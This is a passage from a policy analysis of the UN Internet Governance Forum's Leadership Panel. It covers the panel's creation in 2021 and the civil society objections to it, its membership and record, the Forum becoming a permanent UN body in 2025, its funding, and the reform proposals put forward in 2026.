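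Two open letters with different aims came out that March. The Just Net Coalition, a civil society network, wanted him to drop the body. Parminder Jeet Singh (2021) circulated its letter in *Big Tech governing Big Tech* on 5 March on behalf of 16 networks and organisations. More than 170 groups eventually backed it, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech...*. They expected the body to become the main authority on global digital policy. They also thought it would depend on private money and so fall under the control of big technology companies. The funding concern was reasonable, given the state of the trust fund, but the prediction about authority went well beyond paragraph 93(a), which would let the body relay proposals but not adopt them.

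The other letter, which APC (2021) published on 23 March, was about how to interpret 93(a). Its 16 signatories were Access Now, APC, the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio & Communication, the Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria, CIPESA, the Cyber Cafe Association of India, Derechos Digitales, DigitalSENSE Africa, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, Global Partners Digital, the Internet Governance Caucus, the Media Institute of Southern Africa's Zimbabwe branch, Paradigm Initiative, TEDIC, the Internet Society and the World Wide Web Foundation. They addressed it to the Envoy's office and made these demands:

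- No separate structure outside the Forum should determine or shape its work.
- Any new body should be a peer of the MAG, complement it and take no decisions for the community.
- A strict cost-benefit analysis should guide the decision on whether to create a body at all, since the Forum's main problems were a lack of resources and commitment.
- The Tunis Agenda should set the limits of the body's mandate.
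- The UN should not rush. It should consult widely, take the answers into account and announce the next steps in advance.

These demands left room for a body beside the MAG, as long as it belonged to the Forum.

### The decision

Guterres created the Leadership Panel as a body outside the MAG. On 8 November 2021, the IGF Secretariat's *IGF Leadership Panel* (2021) invited nominations by 29 November, at the request of his Executive Office. The terms of reference were public by 24 November, when critics quoted them in a letter. The opening paragraph of the terms attributes the decision to the Secretary-General.

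UN DESA's part was mostly procedural. It helped write the questionnaire, distributed it to governments and ran the consultation jointly with the Envoy's office and the IGF Secretariat. It does not appear to have published a position on IGF Plus. Its influence is hard to separate from that of the Envoy's office, since Spatolisano held posts in both.

The call for nominations also did not explain why Guterres had passed over a body within the MAG. It cited the Roadmap and "several rounds of open consultations". Spatolisano's argument about reaching new people is the closest the UN came to giving a public reason. It supports a separate body for ministers and chief executives, who are unlikely to spend a year choosing workshops as MAG members do, but it does not address the concern that the new body would compete with the MAG.

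The IGF Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) accepted the decision. Its chair, Anriette Esterhuysen, wrote to Guterres on 29 November 2021 that the MAG's proposals could "still be of value" to the Leadership Panel. In the MAG's letter, *The Internet Governance Forum's role in the Global Digital Compact*, she also listed what the group had done that year about paragraph 93, including a more focused agenda and tracks for senior leaders and parliamentarians.

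Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Singh, for IT for Change and the Just Net Coalition, have very different politics, but they jointly asked Guterres to reverse the decision to create the Leadership Panel. In their letter, reproduced in the Internet Governance Project's *The IGF needs diverse participants, not leaders*, they argued that the Forum exists to widen participation and has no policy positions of its own. They warned that a panel of leaders would choose which ideas to promote, and that people would then compete to have their views treated as the Forum's. Those who lost might stop participating. Mueller and Singh also doubted that the panel's role would stay separate from the MAG's, and they asked civil society and technical groups not to nominate anyone.

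Two days after Singh circulated the letter, the Civil Society Coordination Group announced that it had received too few eligible nominations to continue its own selection process. Singh (2021), in *CSCG nomination process for IGF Leadership Panel*, forwarded the notice and took it as proof that civil society did not support the new body. But the group's coordinators wrote that the result "does not constitute a boycott", though it might reflect doubts about the Leadership Panel. They had given people only a week to apply, which may account for part of the shortage.

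### From "empowered" body to advisory panel

The terms of reference call the Leadership Panel "strategic, empowered, and multistakeholder", which is nearly the Roadmap's wording. But the functions they give the Panel, which the IGF Leadership Panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) reprints, are weaker than those in paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap.

The body proposed in the Roadmap would have addressed urgent issues. The Leadership Panel has the same general purpose, but in practice its members advise on urgent issues and the Forum's priorities, and they can't require anyone to act on their advice.

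The second function changed the most. Under 93(a) the body would "coordinate follow-up action on Forum discussions", which implies tracking a proposal after the annual meeting and getting several organisations to work on it. The Leadership Panel's role is only to "highlight" discussions and possible follow-up actions. The terms of reference do not assign the coordinating role to any other body.

The body proposed in the Roadmap would also have relayed policy approaches and recommendations to decision-making forums. The Leadership Panel "exchanges" the Forum's outputs with other organisations and helps to bring their views into the Forum's agenda. This adds a useful channel back to the Forum, but the Panel's terms of reference refer to "outputs" rather than the Roadmap's "recommendations". A summary of a debate counts as an output even if it recommends nothing. The change suited people who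 feared that the new body would turn discussions into policy, but it also made the Leadership Panel less likely to supply the missing link that the High-level Panel had wanted.

Members also have duties that were not in 93(a), which are to promote the Forum, support its fundraising, encourage senior people to attend and help find future host countries. The MAG continues to lead the annual work programme and the global meeting, with strategic input from the Leadership Panel, and the two remain "distinct entities, but with close linkages". The terms of reference rule out any link between a member's seat and financial contributions, which addresses the fear that companies could buy seats. But the Leadership Panel's own costs come out of the Forum's voluntary funding, and the UN acknowledged that covering them would require more donations.

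### Membership and first appointments

The Leadership Panel has ten members:

- two government representatives, at ministerial level or above, who may also come from certain regional intergovernmental organisations;
- two chief executives or deputies from each of the private sector, the technical community and civil society;
- two prominent people "at large", from outside these groups.

Five more people sit ex officio, because of another post they hold: the MAG's chair, the Envoy on Technology, and senior representatives of the previous, current and next host countries. The ten members serve for two years and elect a chair and vice-chair annually. They are unpaid and meet at least three times a year, normally under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not say who said it. The Secretary-General chooses the members after a public call for nominations, on the recommendation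 of the IGF Secretariat and the Envoy's office.

The panel most resembles the MAG working group's first design, a separate high-level body beside the MAG. It has fewer members than the 25 proposed there, and only the MAG's chair has a seat on the other body. Parts of the other proposals were also kept. The division of labour closely follows the wording of the two-tier design, including the idea of feeding decision-makers' views into the agenda. Businesses had proposed two seats per stakeholder group, although they wanted people at a senior working level within the MAG. The three host-country seats match a suggestion from governments.

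Counting the host countries, governments hold five of the 15 seats, more than any other group. This lends some support to the Internet Governance Project's complaint about growing government influence over the Forum, although five seats are well short of a majority.

Guterres appointed the first members in August 2022, more than eight months after nominations closed. UN News' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022) reported the announcement on 16 August. The government members were Karoline Edtstadler of Austria and Alkesh Kumar Sharma of India. Scoop's *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* lists the other eight as Vinton Cerf, Hatem Dowidar, Lise Fuhr, Maria Fernanda Garza, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Maria Ressa, 'Gbenga Sesan and Lan Xue. Cerf, who became chair, had served on the High-level Panel that proposed IGF Plus.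 Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, became vice-chair.

Poland, Ethiopia and Japan held the host-country seats. Paul Mitchell sat on the panel as chair of the MAG, and Amandeep Singh Gill as the Envoy on Technology. The first term covered the 2022 and 2023 Forum cycles. The new members had just over three months before the 2022 annual meeting opened in Addis Ababa on 28 November.

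## What the Leadership Panel has done and how much of IGF Plus exists

The Leadership Panel gave its fullest account of its work in a 2025 report to Guterres. Its members were assessing themselves, and their first recommendation was that the panel continue, so their claims need some checking against other sources.

### The Leadership Panel's record

By its own count, the IGF Leadership Panel held 13 meetings in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 17 in 2025, most of them online, though its terms of reference require three a year. It also counted five meetings with the MAG in 2025, up from two in 2023. Its list of outside events includes Davos, the G7 and G20 summits, and the Mobile World Congress, one of the technology events that the High-level Panel had wanted to involve in the Cooperation Accelerator.

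The Leadership Panel's main written product is *The Internet We Want*, a framework dated September 2024. The panel drew on the messages of earlier annual meetings to describe an internet that is whole and open, universal and inclusive, free-flowing and trustworthy, safe and secure, and rights-respecting. The framework calls on everyone involved to set goals under each heading, but contains no targets or deadlines of its own. In March 2025 the panel suggested that the Forum use the framework to review progress every year.

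The framework also takes sides on some disputed questions, favouring "light-touch" regulation and the free movement of data across borders, while acknowledging that more and more governments restrict data flows. Mueller and Singh warned in 2021 that a panel of leaders would choose which ideas to promote, and the framework looks like a mild example of that. But the Leadership Panel based the paper on the Forum's own discussions and invited comments at the 2023 meeting in Kyoto.

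The Leadership Panel lists nine contributions to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among governments on digital issues. It lists five more to WSIS+20, the General Assembly's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The diplomats leading the WSIS+20 negotiations asked members of the Leadership Panel and the MAG to form an informal sounding board. The group met several times to answer the diplomats' questions, including on digital sovereignty and "enhanced cooperation", the Tunis Agenda's term for governments working together on internet policy. This was probably the closest the Leadership Panel came to the role in paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap, because people drafting a UN text asked the Forum's representatives for advice, though it is unclear how much of that advice they used.

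The Leadership Panel claimed only "modest success" in fundraising. Private donors gave more than $500,000 in 2025, and host countries had been spending more on the annual meetings. The report's summary mentions a single donation of $500,000 that year, so nearly all the private money may have come from one donor. The panel recommended about $3 million a year for the secretariat, from a mix of donations and the UN's regular budget. That is only slightly more than the Forum's 2019 budget of $2.88 million, before adjusting for inflation.

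Most of the report describes activities, and much less of it covers what changed because of them. In its March 2025 paper on the Forum's future, the Leadership Panel conceded that it was not very clear how the Forum's discussions influence global policy. It proposed tracking what becomes of the Forum's recommendations but did not assign anyone to do it.

*Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026) identified the same gap in the Forum as a whole. Concettina Cassa coordinates the Italian IGF, and Anriette Esterhuysen chaired the MAG in 2020 and 2021. Their paper, written after a webinar on 2 April 2026, found that neither the Leadership Panel nor the MAG has a clear oversight role, so nobody is responsible for making sure the Forum acts on independent evaluations or the advice of expert meetings. It recommended reviewing whether the two bodies should be more integrated, work together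 more closely or have more distinct roles. This reopens the question that the MAG had tried to settle with its three designs in 2020.

### The Leadership Panel's status in 2026

Cassa and Esterhuysen discussed what the Leadership Panel might do "if" it continues, and its status was still uncertain later in the year. The UN does not appear to have announced a renewal or new members in 2026. In July the IGF website still listed the ten people Guterres appointed in August 2022 for two-year terms. The page may have been out of date, since it also named Carol Roach as MAG chair. Jennifer Chung had the job by then, according to the IGF's *MAG 2026 Members* (2026).

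The best evidence that the Leadership Panel still has a future comes from an expert group meeting that UN DESA held in New York on 14 and 15 April. According to the IGF's official report, *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), participants broadly supported continuing the panel "at least through 2026" and deciding on later arrangements after the change of Secretary-General. This was advice to the UN and did not reappoint anyone. The experts also wanted a review of how actively members took part, more members from the Global South, and clearer terms for working with the MAG.

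### How the Forum became permanent

The Forum itself is more secure, though this outcome was not certain. In May 2023, Guterres suggested a new annual Digital Cooperation Forum in a policy brief on the planned Global Digital Compact. It would have overlapped with the IGF. The Leadership Panel argued against parallel UN processes and wanted governments to recognise the IGF as the main multistakeholder platform. Governments adopted the compact in September 2024 without creating the new forum.

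The next decision was about the IGF's own mandate. The Leadership Panel had called for permanent status instead of another extension. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* describes broad support for this among governments and other groups, so it is hard to say how much difference the Panel made.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 on 17 December 2025, two weeks before the mandate ran out. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) contains these main provisions on the Forum:

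- Paragraph 99 makes it "a permanent forum of the United Nations". UN DESA continues to host the secretariat, with "appropriate staffing and resources", in line with UN budget procedures.
- Paragraph 100 calls on the Forum to report its outcomes to relevant UN bodies, and on those bodies to take them into account.
- Paragraph 101 calls for broader participation from developing countries, through a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part.
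- Paragraph 102 calls for stronger intersessional work and support for NRIs.
- Paragraph 103 calls for a stronger secretariat and invites the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund the Forum sustainably.

None of these provisions creates the Accelerator, the Incubator, or the Observatory and Help Desk. In paragraph 97, the resolution welcomes the establishment of the Leadership Panel, but it does not set the Panel's term or functions. Paragraph 100 is the most relevant to the High-level Panel's complaint about a missing link to decision-makers. It gives the Forum reason to expect other UN bodies to read its work, but they don't have to reply or explain why they ignored it. The paragraph also does not cover national parliaments, regulators or companies, which the Policy Incubator would have tried to reach.

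Paragraph 101 was a compromise. According to CADE, some governments wanted a governmental segment at the Forum, partly in response to the Tunis Agenda's call for enhanced cooperation. Others feared that it would make the Forum less multistakeholder, even though parliamentarians already had their own track. The High-level Panel had proposed a separate discussion track for governments in 2019 with little argument. The April 2026 expert meeting suggested adapting the existing high-level sessions into a "Government Dialogue" and letting governments say what they needed from it. This would avoid creating a new structure. But the high-level sessions already existed when the resolution called for broader participation, so a new name alone is unlikely to bring in many more governments.

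The UN has meanwhile put its main work on AI policy in other bodies. In paragraph 88 of the Roadmap, Guterres planned a separate advisory body on AI. He set it up in October 2023, and it delivered its final report in September 2024. It was followed by the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which is to assess evidence on risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to governments and other groups. Resolution 80/173 mentions both but does not give the Forum a role in either. The Leadership Panel suggested that NRIs could host discussions about AI and pass on local views. The IGF's *MAG Working Group on Strategy (WG-Strategy) Online Meeting* (2026) records a similar wish to have the Forum and NRIs reflected in the dialogue, and a plan for the Forum's Policy Network on AI to draft a submission.

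### Funding after permanence

Making the Forum permanent did not settle who would pay for it. The Secretary-General was asked in paragraph 103 to submit a funding proposal during the General Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026. No such proposal appears to have been public by early December, although it may be part of a longer budget document.

Participants in the April expert meeting expected permanence to change the funding model little, with the regular budget paying for only part of the Forum and voluntary contributions still covering most of the cost of staff, premises and activities. Some governments may prefer this. At the webinar on which Cassa and Esterhuysen based their paper, a British official defended voluntary contributions as part of the Forum's past success, though he wanted companies to give more.

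In the short term, the trust fund looks healthier than it did in 2019. The IGF's trust fund statement (2026) shows that income exceeded spending by $616,243 in 2025, leaving an unspent balance of about $3.38 million at the end of the year, slightly more than the Leadership Panel's annual target. But without the private money raised that year, the surplus would have been not much more than $100,000, and the balance could pay for a new post only until it ran out.

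The UN's regular budget also fell from about $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026, with the loss of roughly 2,900 posts, according to *The First Casualty*, a November 2026 opinion piece by Muhammad Shabbir in CircleID. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the United States expects more reforms in the next two budgets, including an end to duplication. The Forum could be an easy target for cuts, since critics have long said that too many bodies discuss digital policy.

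Shabbir's main complaint was about accessibility. Early in 2026, the UN Office at Geneva moved to withdraw captioning and sign language interpretation from the March sessions of the Human Rights Council and of the committee that monitors disability rights. After public complaints and letters to senior officials, the UN restored the money 20 days before the sessions were due to start. The cuts show that even an established UN body can lose services its own members need to take part, so a place in the regular budget is less of a guarantee than it might seem. They are not evidence that the Forum itself has lost any services.

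The High-level Panel wanted the secretariat moved closer to the Secretary-General's office, but UN DESA still hosts it. In 2025 the Leadership Panel was still recommending that the Forum invite the UN's digital technology office to take part in its sessions. Cassa and Esterhuysen wanted a larger secretariat with an executive secretary or another senior manager, and staff for policy analysis and work with governments.

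### The 2019 model and the Forum in 2026

The table compares the High-level Panel's proposal with its nearest equivalents in 2026. The MAG now has 40 members, 18 of them new, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Group Renewed and MAG Chair Appointed* (2026).

| Part of IGF Plus | What the High-level Panel proposed | Nearest equivalent in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
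| Advisory Group | A group based on the MAG that would choose focus issues and look for gaps between institutions | The MAG | Priorities that last more than a year, and oversight of the Forum's work as a whole |
| Cooperation Accelerator | A group that would find common ground between institutions and convene new coalitions | The Leadership Panel's outreach, and dynamic coalitions that organise themselves | A body whose main job is to find overlaps and bring organisations together |
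| Policy Incubator | Policy groups that would turn regulatory gaps into proposals and monitor the results | Best practice forums and policy networks | A way to check for gaps, a regular route to decision-makers, and follow-up |
| Observatory and Help Desk | A source of data and good practice, and a service directing requests to organisations that could help | Reports from NRIs, outside projects such as the Digital Watch Observatory, and training | A shared data service, and a place for governments to take urgent requests |
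| Trust fund | A dedicated fund with money from governments, international organisations and companies | The existing voluntary trust fund | Predictable income |
| Secretariat link | A link to the Office of the Secretary-General | A secretariat in UN DESA, and a Leadership Panel whose members the Secretary-General appoints | A direct link for the secretariat itself |

The Leadership Panel, the main new body to come out of the process, was not in the 2019 model. Of the parts that were, the Advisory Group has the closest equivalent today, and the Help Desk is probably the furthest from existing.

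The Policy Incubator is harder to judge, because the Forum's intersessional groups do some of its work. Mallory Knodel, in *Shaping What Comes Next* (2026), gave two examples after attending the expert meeting for the Social Web Foundation. A best practice forum had mapped international cybersecurity norms and produced work that fed into UN processes and national debates. The Policy Network on Meaningful Access had made recommendations on connectivity that people took up in discussions of the Global Digital Compact. These examples are better than the ones APC offered in 2020, because Knodel said where the work went. But Knodel did not point to any wording in the compact or any national rule that came from the work, so its effect on policy is still unproven.

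### The 2026 proposals

In 2026, several people proposed ways to fill the gaps without adding permanent bodies. Cassa and Esterhuysen proposed that the Forum become a "policy incubator", the High-level Panel's term, which would help to develop proposals but leave decisions to others. One way to do this would be through NRI Laboratories, voluntary sessions at the annual meeting where national and regional forums with a shared problem would compare what they had tried. The labs could publish case studies, lessons and voluntary recommendations, and forums could hold similar sessions at home. The labs would give small countries access to practical experience, but they would not look for gaps in regulation or follow a proposal after the meeting, both of which the 2019 Incubator was meant to do.

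Jordan Carter, of the organisation that runs Australia's .au domain, had a narrower idea. Each year the Forum would choose one or two topics, such as age limits for social media, and gather views from NRIs and intersessional groups. The MAG and the secretariat would then turn these views into a short brief for decision-makers, with the main options and trade-offs and sometimes a recommendation. Taking part would be voluntary, and Cassa and Esterhuysen pointed out that a brief could set out competing views without claiming consensus. That makes the proposal more realistic than asking the whole Forum to agree on a recommendation.

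Carol Roach, the outgoing chair of the MAG, suggested that a proposed help desk for new participants could also offer expertise to national institutions, for instance by supporting a government running a public consultation on its AI strategy. This is more modest than the 2019 Help Desk, which would also have dealt with crises. The Forum has plenty of experience with consultations, so it could probably do this well, but it would need staff or volunteers to answer requests.

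The expert group preferred "policy labs", temporary groups that would work on an emerging issue and write a short paper with practical options for follow-up. It recommended a one-year trial and wanted the labs to build on existing mechanisms where possible. It also proposed planning intersessional work over three years and streamlining the best practice forums and policy networks. Chengetai Masango, who heads the secretariat, told the MAG's strategy group later that month that the Forum should consolidate its existing work before expanding it. This is sensible for a small office, but it leaves less room for the more ambitious parts of IGF Plus.

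A new format won't help much unless the Forum writes for specific readers. Cassa and Esterhuysen described the current IGF Messages as extracts chosen overnight from workshop organisers' submissions. They thought the Messages were good enough to tell the public what people had discussed but too weak to influence policy. They recommended that the MAG commit to one or two issues for two or three years, each tied to a decision that another body was due to make. The Forum could then ask the intended readers whether they had received its papers and used them. This is the most useful of the 2026 proposals, because it would identify the decision-maker before the work began and give the Forum a way to find out if it had failed.

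The expert group asked the secretariat to consult the Forum's community and then recommended a work plan that would assign tasks and deadlines. Finding a host for the annual meeting was another continuing problem, even though helping with this is one of the Leadership Panel's duties. The experts suggested using a UN regional headquarters if no country came forward. On 16 April, the day after the experts finished, Kenya announced that it would host the 2026 meeting (IGF, 2026). Cassa and Esterhuysen wanted the Forum to test NRI Laboratories and topic briefs at that meeting, which will run in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026.
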